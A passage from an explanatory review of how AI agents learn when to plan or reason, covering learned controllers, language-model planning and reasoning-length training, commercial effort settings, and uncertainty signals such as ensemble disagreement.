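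The planner has a perfect model of the environment and uses A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising routes first. Each environment has 20 layouts. The fast policy learned by copying the planner on 10 of them, so the other 10 are new to it.

Labiosa and Hanna gave the controller three signals instead of raw observations: the fast policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, and the option the controller chose last. They reasoned that a controller trained on raw observations could fail in unfamiliar states for the same reason that the fast policy does. The controller also receives these signals from its three previous decisions, so it can detect whether uncertainty is rising and whether the agent is getting closer to the goal.

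The uncertainty score comes from four separately trained copies of the fast policy. When actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot arm, the score is the ensemble disagreement,

u(s) = Σⱼ Varᵢ[μᵢⱼ],

where μᵢⱼ is component *j* of the action that copy *i* proposes. When the agent picks from a list of actions, the score is the entropy of the copies' average probabilities p̄,

u(s) = −Σₐ p̄(a) log p̄(a).

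The entropy is high when the copies disagree, but it is just as high when all four agree that two actions are about equally good. The important property for training is that the agent can compute such scores without searching. How far they can be trusted is a separate problem.

Labiosa and Hanna trained the controller with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that shifts a policy in small steps toward choices that earned more reward than expected. They trained 30 controllers per environment and tested each on 300 episodes. Besides Box Push and Navigation, they used Maze, DoorKey (the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door) and Fetch (a seven-jointed arm reaches around obstacles). The table gives average returns, with the best fixed strategy in bold.

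| Environment | Trained controller | Always react | Always short plans | Always medium plans | Always long plans | Reactions as a share of the controller's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −306.1 | **−44.7** | −59.8 | 44.4% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −126.7 | **−27.2** | −32.0 | 23.8% |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | **−30.0** | 77.0% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | **−24.5** | 51.1% |
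| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | **−41.2** | −45.4 | −46.9 | 20.0% |

The trained controller beat every fixed strategy in all five environments. It needed 59% less time than the best fixed strategy in Fetch and 46% less in Box Push, but only 8% less in DoorKey and 4% less in Navigation. The best fixed plan length also differs between environments, so a designer choosing one would need to test them all first.

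Labiosa and Hanna didn't test a simple rule that plans whenever uncertainty passes a threshold, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from training the controller and how much from having an uncertainty score at all. They also describe no separate set of layouts for testing, so the controller may have practised on all the layouts that were unfamiliar to the fast policy.

### Which signals matter

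Labiosa and Hanna retrained the controller with one input removed at a time to find out which inputs it relies on. The full controller averaged −24.1 over the five environments. The average fell to −25.7 without the distance to the goal, −27.0 without the previous choice, −36.8 without the uncertainty score, and −43.5 without the history.

The uncertainty score looks even more important when we compare these results with the fixed strategies. Without it, the controller beats the best fixed plan only in Fetch, where it scores −16.1. It ties in Navigation, does slightly worse in DoorKey and Maze, and does far worse in Box Push, at −73.9 against −44.7. So in four of the five environments, a designer without an uncertainty score would have done as well or better by always using the best single plan length.

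The history can also show that the fast policy has made no progress for several steps, which would be enough to trigger a switch to planning. In Navigation, the controller appeared to make this switch when the fast policy got stuck against an object. But this signal arrives only after the fast policy has gone wrong, so it can help a robot that is stuck against a box but can't prevent one from knocking over a ladder.

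### How the price of planning changes the choice

Labiosa and Hanna then varied how many of the layouts the fast policy had trained on. The controller reacted more often when the policy had trained on more of them, and it stopped planning when the policy had trained on all of them. This is what we would want from a controller that tracks the fast policy's competence.

Making planning slower also led to more reacting. Labiosa and Hanna tried values of α from 0.1, where a 15-step plan takes 1.5 time units to compute, to 5, where it takes 75. At the higher values, the controller reacted in unfamiliar layouts even though the fast policy acted poorly there, because the wasted moves took less time than planning would have. This is sensible in a task where a poor move only wastes time. The mix of short, medium and long plans hardly changed as α rose. They conclude that the controller had learned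 when to plan but not how long to plan for.

Random disturbances had a similar effect. When the agent's actions became slightly unreliable, reactions rose from about 45% of choices to 70%, and long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. The agent follows each plan to the end without checking whether it still fits, so small errors have more time to build up during a long plan. At higher noise levels, short and medium plans became a little more common again, since half the layouts were still unfamiliar to the fast policy. An agent that could interrupt its plans might have kept using long ones.

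### Training the fast policy at the same time

The fast policy was fixed in these experiments, but Labiosa and Hanna let it keep learning in a further experiment on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze. They stored every action the planner chose and regularly retrained all four copies of the fast policy to reproduce those actions. This is distillation in which the controller's choices determine the training examples for the fast policy.

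The controller plans where uncertainty is high, because planning brings more reward there. Each plan adds training examples from those states. Once the copies have learned from these examples, they agree, so the uncertainty score falls and the controller goes back to reacting. Eventually, it stops planning in all three environments.

The agent met the same 20 layouts throughout, so the experiment doesn't test how it would handle a new one. On a new layout, the uncertainty score should rise and the controller should plan again, but either step could fail. The copies might agree on a wrong action, keeping the score low. The controller might also respond badly to a high score, because it almost never received one late in training. Labiosa and Hanna suggest testing whether a controller can adjust when the fast policy gets worse, which would at least check the second step.

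### Box Push and permanent mistakes

Box Push is the only one of the five tasks in which a mistake can be permanent, so it comes closest to a safety problem. The agent pushes three boxes onto targets in a 6-by-6 grid and can't pull them back out of a corner.

Always making short, five-step plans gave the worst result in the study. Five steps are often too few to find the long sequence of pushes that solves the puzzle, so the agent spent computation on planning and still failed. The trained controller made long plans 55.6% of the time and otherwise reacted, never choosing a short or medium plan. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that it had learned to avoid both reacting and making short plans in states where a mistake would cause failure.

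That may be true, but the results have a simpler explanation. The controller could score well by planning in layouts that the fast policy doesn't know and reacting in those it does. The drop to −73.9 without the uncertainty score fits this explanation. The controller also has no input for whether a mistake could be undone. It must treat standing beside a box in the middle of the grid the same as standing beside a box one push away from a corner if the uncertainty, the distance and the recent choices are the same. A direct test would compare how often the controller plans just before a push that could trap a box and just before a harmless move with the same uncertainty, but the paper reports only overall shares.

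Removing the distance to the goal improved the score in Box Push from −24.3 to −20.9. Labiosa and Hanna don't explain why. Perhaps distance is a poor guide in this kind of puzzle, because the agent sometimes has to push a box away from its target to avoid trapping it.

The reward also made permanent mistakes unusually easy to learn from. After trapping a box, the agent loses a point for every further step until the episode ends, so the mistake brings a large penalty in the same unit as everything else. A delivery robot whose reward measured only time might lose nothing by toppling a ladder, so training would not teach its controller to plan before nudging one.

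### Deciding when to stop planning

Labiosa and Hanna penalize planning by the same amount wherever the agent is. For many robots, the downside of planning depends on location, as it did for the robot that absorbed radiation while it planned. An underwater vehicle that relies on a remote server can plan only at the surface, where it has a satellite link.

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes developed their controller for such cases from an earlier one for a simpler problem. In *Stop! Planner Time* (2024), they considered an agent that plans once, before it moves. At each step, the controller either lets the planner continue, with a penalty that stays fixed throughout the problem, or stops it and has the agent carry out the best plan so far. It can also adjust the planner to look for a rough plan quickly or a good plan slowly.

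One of their test problems shows why a myopic estimate does badly here. A submarine looks for treasure, and deeper treasures tend to be worth more. The current plan may barely improve for a while, then improve suddenly when the planner finds a route to a richer treasure. In almost all their problems, the planner needed more than one step to produce any plan. A controller that estimated the value of the next step from the previous one would find no improvement and stop planning immediately.

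The controller also has to estimate how good the current plan is. The planner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the cost, but early on these are far apart, and a controller that relied on their midpoint stopped planning too soon. Another version measured the plan's quality at every step. This increased the computation needed for planning by roughly 50% to 100%, and the controller learned to stop planning almost immediately.

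Budd, Lacerda and Hawes instead trained the controller on the final outcome. Its inputs are summary statistics about the planner's progress and facts about the problem, such as the penalty for time spent thinking and how often actions fail. From these it learns the usual benefit of further planning. On 1,000 new problems in each of two domains, the submarine search and a racetrack, it had significantly lower total penalties than both alternatives. It planned for less time when the penalty for thinking was high, and it switched the planner toward quick, rough plans.

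### Deciding where to plan

Budd and colleagues extended this method in 2026 to agents that alternate between planning and moving. Their metalevel decision process has the same kind of state as Lin's, (s, χ), which combines the agent's situation with the internal state of the planner. The controller's moves are "plan", together with a setting for the planner, and "act", which takes the next action in the current plan. The cost of a move is

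C(s, π_χ(s)) for acting, and C(s, nop) for planning.

Here π_χ(s) is the action that the current plan recommends, and nop means doing nothing in the outside world. Planning in a radioactive cell therefore incurs the same penalty as standing there, so thinking needs no separate penalty.

Suppose a robot needs six seconds of planning to find a good route. It absorbs 5 units of radiation per second where it stands, but would absorb 1 unit per second in a sheltered spot a few steps along its way. One second of planning is enough to find the path to the shelter. The robot absorbs 30 units while planning if it does all its planning immediately, but only 10 if it plans for one second, walks to the shelter and plans for five more seconds there. Now suppose that each second of planning saves 6 units later in the journey. A myopic controller compares 6 with 5, plans for another second, and repeats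 the comparison until it has absorbed all 30.

The planner's full state is far too large for a network to learn from, so Budd and colleagues again replaced it with summary statistics and added a short description of the problem. They trained the controller on 10,000 randomly generated problems using DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that learns to predict the total future cost of each move. They then tested it on 1,000 new problems, comparing it with Lin's myopic method, their own 2024 controller, and agents that divide their time between planning and acting in a fixed ratio.

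The racetrack task has two finish lines, and an obstacle may block the nearer one. The agent finds out only when it gets there. A good strategy is to make a simple plan for reaching the nearer line and work out the harder route to the other line only if the obstacle is there. The trained controller followed this pattern, planning more when the obstacle was present and doing some of that planning after reaching it. The 2024 version, which must do all its planning at the start, had 30% more excess cost than the new controller, and the best fixed ratio had 51% more.

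The differences were larger in the radioactive area. The 2024 controller had 2.9 times as much excess cost as the new one. It did worse than even the myopic method and was not significantly better than the best fixed ratio. It could account for the radiation at the starting point but couldn't delay planning until it reached a safer place. When Budd and colleagues stopped the new controller from adjusting the planner's settings, its performance there hardly changed, so nearly all of its advantage came from looking ahead. On the racetrack, the same restriction made results 18% worse.

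Summary statistics can hide differences that matter, and Budd and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Suppose that whenever two situations look the same to the controller, the true costs of each move differ by at most ε. Then the controller's total cost exceeds the optimum by at most

2ε · C_max · H²,

where C_max is the highest cost of a single step and H is the longest expected length of a task. The bound is loose. With H = 80, C_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, it comes to 128, although the whole task can't cost more than 80 on average. Its practical use is as advice to designers, who should choose statistics that keep situations apart when they call for different choices. The inputs in Box Push break this rule if they make a harmless push look the same as a fatal one.

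The method has another safety limitation. The controller can choose to plan at any point along the agent's route, but it can't change the route to reach a good place for planning. If the only sheltered spot is off to one side, the planner won't send the agent there to plan, and the controller can't. A delivery robot with this design could stop before the ladder or beside it, but it wouldn't back into a side corridor to plan. The controller also needs practice problems that resemble the real ones, and the planner needs an accurate model of the environment.

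### Planning without stopping

Some agents keep acting while a planner works in the background, either because they can't pause or because they don't need to. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller for this situation in real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. The controller chooses a planning time of one to four frames. The fast policy plays every frame except the last, when the planner's move is used. The planner takes the fast policy's moves into account, so it plans for the position the game will have reached by then. Even the shortest option includes a search of 32 simulations, so the controller decides how long to search rather than whether to.

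Training includes no explicit penalty for computation. The only drawback of a longer search is whatever happens in the game during the extra frames. The controller scored 2,370 in Pac-Man, compared with 2,149 for the best fixed planning time. It scored 45.6 against 27.6 in Tetris and 16.54 against 14.91 in Snake. It also beat fixed planning times in timed versions of Hex and Go.

Muppidi and colleagues describe the controller as planning deeply when a state is dangerous or constrained. Their measurements fit that description in Tetris, where it searched longer on crowded boards, and in Snake, where it searched longer when the snake had little room. They don't fit it in Pac-Man, where the controller chose the shortest search when a ghost was close and the longest when the ghosts were far away. Planning while the ghosts are far away is probably the better strategy in a game like this, since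 a nearby ghost can catch Pac-Man during a long search.

Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, found the same pattern in a wheeled robot. The robot carries out one plan while it computes the next. The controller decides how long the robot should commit to the next plan, which also sets how much computation the planner gets. A longer commitment allows a better plan, but the robot ignores new sensor readings until the commitment ends. The reward penalizes distance from the goal and subtracts 3,000 for a collision, so here the designers did include a kind of harm in the objective.

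The inputs also include information about danger that Labiosa and Hanna's controller lacks, such as the earliest moment at which any of the planner's simulated paths breaks a constraint, and how far the planner's recent predictions have differed from what happened. Over 300 simulated runs on three obstacle courses, the robot reached its goal without a collision 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the best single fixed commitment length. Without the statistics from the planner, the success rate fell to 86%. On a physical robot, the same controller made long commitments at the start, while looking for a route, and cut them to a tenth of a second as the robot passed another moving robot.

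Magnino and colleagues also simulated a drone carrying a load on a cable. Their controller succeeded in 80% of trials, while every fixed commitment length failed. The drone made long commitments during steady flight and short ones near its targets, where it had to settle the swinging load.

In a third task, a robot pushed a T-shaped block into place. The controller chose the same commitment every time and matched the best fixed setting exactly. The planner's model of the physics was perfect, nothing disturbed the block, and the reward didn't increase for finishing sooner or computing less. The robot therefore had little to gain from checking its surroundings more often, so the controller had little incentive during training to vary its choice.

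## How do language-model agents learn when to plan?

The controllers described so far are small networks that work alongside a separate fast policy and planner. A language model can fill all three roles, because acting, planning and choosing between them all consist of writing text. At each step of a task, the model can react by writing an action immediately, or escalate to explicit reasoning by writing a plan marker and a plan before the action.

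Paglieri and colleagues (September 2025, revised February 2026) trained a language-model agent to decide when to plan. They describe it as three policies: one decides whether to plan, one writes the plan, and one picks the action. A single network computes all three. When the agent doesn't write a new plan, the old one stays in its input, so it usually has some guidance even when it reacts quickly. For example, a plan to go east and look for iron can cover dozens of steps.

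A plan in this sense doesn't have to involve search. The researchers wrote 16 prompts to produce example plans, and only one included an explicit instruction to consider different approaches. The others were requests for things like the next subgoal or the next few steps.

### What a new plan is worth

Paglieri and colleagues define the benefit of writing a new plan as the *planning advantage*,

A_plan(cₜ) = E[ V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁) ].

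Here cₜ is the agent's input at step t, pₜ is the new plan, pₜ₋₁ is the old one, and V is the agent's expected reward from acting on a given plan. The average runs over all the plans the model might write.

This corresponds to the benefit term in Russell and Wefald's value of computation, except that it can be negative, because here the new plan replaces the old one even when it is worse. Their agent keeps the better of its old and new choices. Suppose the old plan is worth 10 and a new one is equally likely to be worth 12 or 6. Planning gains 1 on average if the agent can keep the better plan, but loses 1 on average if it has to adopt the new one, even if planning takes no time or compute.

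Planning also has a cost, which the researchers split into three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The token cost is proportional to the length of the plan (a token is a word or part of a word). The latency cost is the harm done by delay, which is zero in their experiments because the games wait for the agent to move. The last part is the cost of instability,

C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q),

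where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If Q is 0.6, planning at every step costs 0.4k and planning at every fourth step costs 0.1k. If every plan were perfect, frequent replanning would do no harm. The formula is only a way of describing the problem, and the researchers never calculate it during training. An agent that keeps changing its mind earns less reward, and training can discourage the habit through that loss.

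### Planning too often and too rarely

Paglieri and colleagues prompted Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to plan at fixed intervals, without extra training, and found that intermediate intervals had an advantage. One test was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent reads descriptions of its surroundings and earns rewards for 22 achievements such as making tools. Over 100 games, the model's average score was 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step scored almost the same as never planning but used about 69 times as many tokens.

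The other test was a maze-like graph in which the agent sees only the nodes near it. The researchers counted how often the agent backtracked, meaning it returned to the node it had occupied two steps earlier. Agents that planned at every step backtracked most, and they reached the target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. Agents that never planned also backtracked often. This fits the idea that a plan keeps behavior consistent while the agent follows it. The researchers suspect that longer inputs also distract the model, though this seems less likely here because the agent's input keeps only the latest plan.

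The best planning interval varies between models, and planning rarely or not at all can be best. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the graph task with no plan, or with one plan at the start, than with more plans. A designer can't reuse one model's planning interval for another and expect it to work well, which is a reason to let the agent learn its own.

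### Two stages of training

When models were told to plan only if necessary, they tended to plan at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages.

In the first stage, the 70B model played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at a fixed interval that varied from game to game between 2 and 12 steps. The 8B model then trained to reproduce these games, writing a plan wherever the larger model had written one. Since the timing came from a preset interval, the examples could teach the 8B model what a plan looks like and that it may plan at some steps and not at others, but little about which moments call for a plan.

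That had to come from the second stage, in which the model played Crafter itself and trained on its rewards with PPO, the algorithm that Labiosa and Hanna used. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies without plans, without the examples, or without reinforcement learning.

| Model and training | When it plans | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, prompted only | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
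| 70B, prompted only | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, prompted only | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, examples only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, examples only | Model chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Model chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, both stages | Model chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

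The fully trained 8B agent scored 0.387, slightly above the best 70B result of 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. It had a small advantage, since it had practised the game and the 70B model had not. A more informative comparison is with the 8B agent that went through both training stages without plans. That agent scored 0.298, so learning to plan raised the reward by about 30%.

Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the agent to plan well. Without the examples, the agent that was free to plan scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of the agent that never planned. Paglieri and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behavior a model already shows and seldom produces a new strategy. The untrained 8B model planned badly, so training had few good plans to reinforce. The model also did not learn to stop planning, and was still writing over 10,000 tokens.

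Reinforcement learning improved the agent's timing only modestly. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to classify the plans from 100 games. By its assessment, the trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had good reason to replace another 41%, for example because a monster had appeared. About two-fifths of the plans fell into neither group. After training on examples alone, the figures were 16% and 35%.

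The agent's planning habits also depend on training settings unrelated to the value of a plan. Training normally includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. In one set of runs where this term was too weak, the agent ended up writing a single plan at the start of each game and never revising it. An agent that plans less as training goes on has therefore not necessarily learned when plans are useful.

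### Has the planning moved into the weights?

In principle, the agent's training objective reduces the reward according to how many tokens each plan uses. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized frequent planning and long responses in early runs, the agents often stopped planning altogether. A likely reason is that the penalties applied from the start of training, while planning helped only once the agents wrote plans worth following. They dropped the penalties, and the agents still learned to plan less often and more briefly.

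In a later experiment, Paglieri and colleagues brought back the token penalty, at 0.001 or 0.005 per token. Agents with a penalty wrote fewer and shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently trained agent internalizes planning, so that its weights come to contain strategies it once had to write out.

This may be right, and it would resemble distillation. But the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that by the end of training the agent could score well in Crafter with few written plans. An agent that looks ahead inside the network, without writing anything down, would produce this result and could handle a new problem much as it would with a written plan. An agent that has learned from practice what to do in the situations Crafter keeps producing would score just as well, but it would fail if the recipe for a pickaxe changed. The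 written plans may also have stopped affecting the agent's actions much by then, in which case dropping them would lose little.

A test with altered rules could separate these explanations, but the researchers report none.

A penalty on written plans also removes something people can use. In another experiment, a person wrote the plans and the trained agent carried them out. After about 20 attempts, it mined a diamond and completed the game, which none of the agents had done alone. Agents that had only learned from examples followed such plans less reliably. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that people still need written plans to understand and control an agent, even if the agent can do without them. Whether written reasoning also makes an agent's decisions safer is a separate question.

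### Putting the value of computation into the reward

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied Russell and Wefald's theory more directly. They worked with single questions, where the model can write a chain of reasoning before it answers. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a chain z is

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ log l(z).

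The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The last term penalizes the reasoning's length, where l(z) is the number of tokens and γ is 0.1. If 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 1.39 − 0.46 = 0.93. If they raise it from 0.90 to 0.95, the reward is 0.05 − 0.46 = −0.41, so the reasoning wasn't worth writing. Because the penalty is logarithmic, doubling the length always increases it by the same amount, whether the reasoning grows from 10 tokens to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

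In Russell and Wefald's theory, a computation that can't change the agent's choice gets no credit. The reward used here, however, is positive for 20 tokens that raise the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the model would have picked that answer anyway.

To train on this reward, De Sabbata and colleagues adapted the method that Anthony, Tian and Barber used for Hex. The model writes four chains for each question. The researchers discard those that lead to a wrong answer and train the model on the remaining chain with the highest reward. They then repeat the process with the improved model. If the model can't find the answer, they give it the answer as a hint and ask for a new chain.

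This procedure uses less of the theory than the formula suggests. The term log π(y | x), which measures how well the model does without reasoning, is the same for all four chains, so it doesn't affect which chain wins. Training favors the correct chain that best combines a confident answer with brevity, and the model learns to write little when a short chain is enough.

De Sabbata and colleagues tested three models that are small by the standards of late 2026: Microsoft's Phi-2, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The baseline was STaR, a similar training method that selects reasoning chains by correctness alone. The new method matched STaR's accuracy on all three models with 20% to 27% fewer tokens. On Phi-2, for example, the new method reached 64.7% accuracy with 123 tokens per answer, while STaR reached 63.2% with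 157.

To check whether the models had learned to adapt or just to write less, the researchers called a question easy if Phi-2 could answer it without reasoning. After training, Mistral-7B wrote 32 tokens on easy questions and 125 on hard ones. When trained with STaR instead, it wrote 98 and 149. So most of the saving came from easy questions, which need less reasoning. The researchers caution that their prompts included examples with longer reasoning for harder questions, which probably contributed to the effect.

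On MMLU, a broad knowledge test not used in training, the models also wrote 29% to 55% fewer tokens than with STaR, with about the same accuracy. Phi-2 cut its reasoning by 37% in macroeconomics, where reasoning didn't help it, but by only 12% in mathematics, where reasoning did help. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test agents that act over many steps.

### Whether to reason, and how much

In *When2Think* (September 2026), Shim, Kim and colleagues train a model to decide both whether to reason and when to stop. The model can write a block of reasoning before its answer, or leave the block empty and answer directly. During training, the researchers make it do each half the time so that it gets experience of both.

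They first let a reference model attempt each problem 16 times. From these attempts they calculate α, which is 0.9 times the share of correct answers, and τ, the average number of tokens used. A high α marks an easy problem. The reward for a new response is

r = V · (1 + 0.05 λ) − α,

where V is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The factor λ sets the size of a small bonus for efficiency. It is 1 for a direct answer. For an answer with reasoning it is

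λ = exp(−T α / τ),

where T is the number of tokens in the response. The bonus shrinks as the response gets longer, and it shrinks faster on easy problems.

Suppose the reference model always solves a problem, so α is 0.9. A correct reasoned answer of typical length has λ = 0.41 and earns a bonus of 0.020, compared with 0.05 for a correct direct answer. The direct answer therefore has the higher expected reward if it is at most about 3% less likely to be right. If the reference model solves the problem in only 2 of its 16 attempts, the bonus for a typical reasoned answer rises to 0.045, and the direct answer must be at most about 0.5% less likely to be right. The model should therefore skip reasoning only where this hardly affects accuracy. A wrong answer loses the same amount of reward whatever its consequences, which is reasonable for mathematics problems.

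Shim and colleagues trained a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. After training, the model reasoned on about 20% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, a set graded by difficulty, and on more than 70% of the hardest. It used 619 tokens on the easiest problems, down from 1,199 before training, and its accuracy on them rose from 92.1% to 95.8%. On the hardest problems, it used a third fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy.

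When2Think's headline result is on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 difficult problems. The share that the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while token use fell by 27.9%. The model chose to reason on every problem, so the gain can't come from choosing *whether* to reason. Some of it probably reflects extra training on mathematics. DeepScaleR-Preview, which started from the same base model and trained on the same problems without the new reward, solved 58% and used fewer tokens (8,473 against 10,236). It was also about five points more accurate on the hardest MATH-500 problems. When2Think's clearest advantage is on easy problems, where it uses about half as many tokens as DeepScaleR-Preview.

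Training also affects the two decisions differently when the subject changes. On a broad set of questions from 13 disciplines, it made the model more accurate and cut its token use by 8% to 16%. But the share of questions on which the model reasoned fell by only 4 percentage points for easy questions and 0.4 for hard ones. Outside mathematics, it had learned to reason more briefly but hardly ever to skip reasoning. In a larger version with 7 billion parameters, training improved the AIME results but increased the number of tokens, so a well-trained controller can also make a model reason more when it has been reasoning too little.

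### How current commercial models decide

The leading commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable than these research models, and some of them also choose when to reason. Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* describes adaptive thinking, in which Claude judges how complex each request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer. It may answer a simple factual question directly but reason at length about a difficult bug. When it works as an agent, it can also reason between actions, after seeing each result.

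Developers can use a setting called effort to influence when Claude reasons before responding. At the default level, "high", Claude almost always reasons. At "low" it skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at the two highest levels it always reasons. Developers can also write instructions about when to reason. One of Anthropic's sample prompts includes the point that reasoning adds delay and ends with "When in doubt, respond directly." Such an instruction applies to every request in the conversation, including any where doubt is a good reason to think longer. Anthropic advises developers to test these instructions on a sample of their own requests and compare answer quality, delay and token use.

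Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, always has the option to reason because Anthropic doesn't let developers turn off adaptive thinking. The same is true of Opus 5.5, but developers can turn it off on the smaller Haiku 5.5, except at the highest effort levels.

Google similarly offers a setting, introduced in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025), that limits how deeply the model can reason. By default, Gemini 3 models adjust their thinking dynamically.

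OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes how developers can choose the level of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra offers five levels, from "low" to "max". Its reasoning can't be turned off, but that of smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna can. A developer's program can change the level during a conversation, raising it for difficult work and lowering it for routine follow-ups. The program then does part of the controller's job and has to recognize the difficult steps itself.

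In an agent, such a setting can affect more than the length of the reasoning. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that effort in Anthropic's coding tool influences how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. If a developer lowers the effort to save time on a request to delete old files, the agent may also open fewer of those files before deleting them.

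## How can the controller tell that the fast policy is wrong before it searches?

The best evidence that the fast policy has made a mistake is that search would choose a better action, but the controller has this evidence only after searching, so it can't use it to decide whether to search. The agent in *Second Thoughts* (2026) compares a planned action with the fast policy's own action before accepting the plan. The comparison takes eight simulated futures, four for each option. Finding a plan to compare takes about 4,000, because the planner simulates 256 candidates four times each in each of four rounds. The agent has already done this computation even if it rejects the plan.

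The controller therefore needs a signal that takes less computation than searching and tends to accompany mistakes. Designers use disagreement between copies of the policy, the policy's uncertainty about which action to take, signs that the task is going badly, and predictions learned from past searches. Each signal misses some mistakes.

### Disagreement between copies

Ensemble disagreement measures how much the choice of action depends on randomness in training. The designer trains several copies of the fast policy from different random starting weights, usually on the same data. The copies should agree where the data make clear what to do, but may choose different actions where there is little data.

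Labiosa and Hanna measured disagreement over continuous actions as the variance between the copies' outputs. For actions picked from a list, they used the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which mixes disagreement with hesitation. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, give the standard formula for separating them:

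D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

Here pₘ is the set of probabilities that copy *m* gives to the actions, p̄ is the average over all M copies, H is entropy and D is the disagreement. Suppose four copies choose between nudging the ladder and taking the detour.

| Output of the four copies | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of each copy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give each action 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
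| Two give the nudge 100%, two give the detour 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| All give the nudge 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all four copies are certain of the nudge, every measure is zero, whether the nudge is harmless or disastrous.

### Why copies make the same mistake

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain what disagreement leaves out by splitting a model's error into parts. For squared error, the split is

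average of (fₘ − f\*)² = (f̄ − f\*)² + average of (fₘ − f̄)²,

where fₘ is the output of copy *m*, f̄ is the copies' average and f\* is the right output. The last term is the disagreement. The term before it is the error that the copies share, and comparing them with one another can't reveal it.

Suppose the robot should stop at the ladder, so the right speed is 0, and four copies output 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 meters per second. Their average squared error is 0.25005, and 0.00005 of that comes from disagreement among the copies.

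Copies of the policy share errors because they learn from the same examples. If every obstacle in the training data was a box, each copy can learn to nudge whatever blocks the corridor, even if the copies started with different weights. If the search that produced the examples used a world model in which ladders slide like boxes, every copy will learn that mistake too.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this problem by training networks to fit a simple curve. In the steepest part of the curve, the networks made similar errors, so they disagreed little even though their predictions were wrong. Disagreement also missed some of the variation that would come from collecting a different set of training data. Training each copy on a different resample of the data still underestimated this variation. The researchers advise treating disagreement as a lower bound on a model's epistemic uncertainty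 and checking for shared errors on data not used in training.

How much the copies differ also depends on the type of network. Vieira and colleagues studied graph networks, which process data such as road maps and molecules, and found that separately trained copies made very similar predictions. In image recognition, an ensemble typically gives the right answer about 20% more probability than a single network. In their graph classification tasks, the gain was below 1%, and it was no larger when the test data differed from the training data. They link this to the way graph networks average information between neighboring points, so a policy that works from camera images may have the problem to a lesser degree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) adds that measuring disagreement doesn't directly compare a new input with the training inputs. Designers therefore have to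 test whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs.

Different language models can share errors as well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same legal questions. Those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Polling several models is therefore a weak check on a language-model agent.

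### Hesitation, lost progress and surprise

The controller can use the entropy of a single policy's action distribution, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over the available actions and requires no extra copies of the policy. Entropy can mislead the controller because it is high when two routes are equally good, where search would gain little, and low when the policy is confidently wrong. For a policy that generates continuous movements, designers can sample several movements and measure their spread.

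The controller can also track whether the policy is making progress on the task. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate how close a robot policy is to finishing, using 200 recorded runs per task, each labeled only as a success or a failure. When the estimate shows a loss of progress, a planner searches for a short correction and then returns control to the policy. On simulated kitchen tasks with altered starting positions, this raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. On a physical arm with a different policy, the success rate rose from 40% to 60%.

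A loss of progress can reveal a confident error that every copy would repeat, but only after the error has begun to affect the task. The signal is unreliable early on, when even successful runs look far from completion, so Crosby and colleagues suppress alarms for about the first three seconds. It also misses harm that doesn't slow the task, as when a robot pushes a ladder out of its way while an electrician is standing on it.

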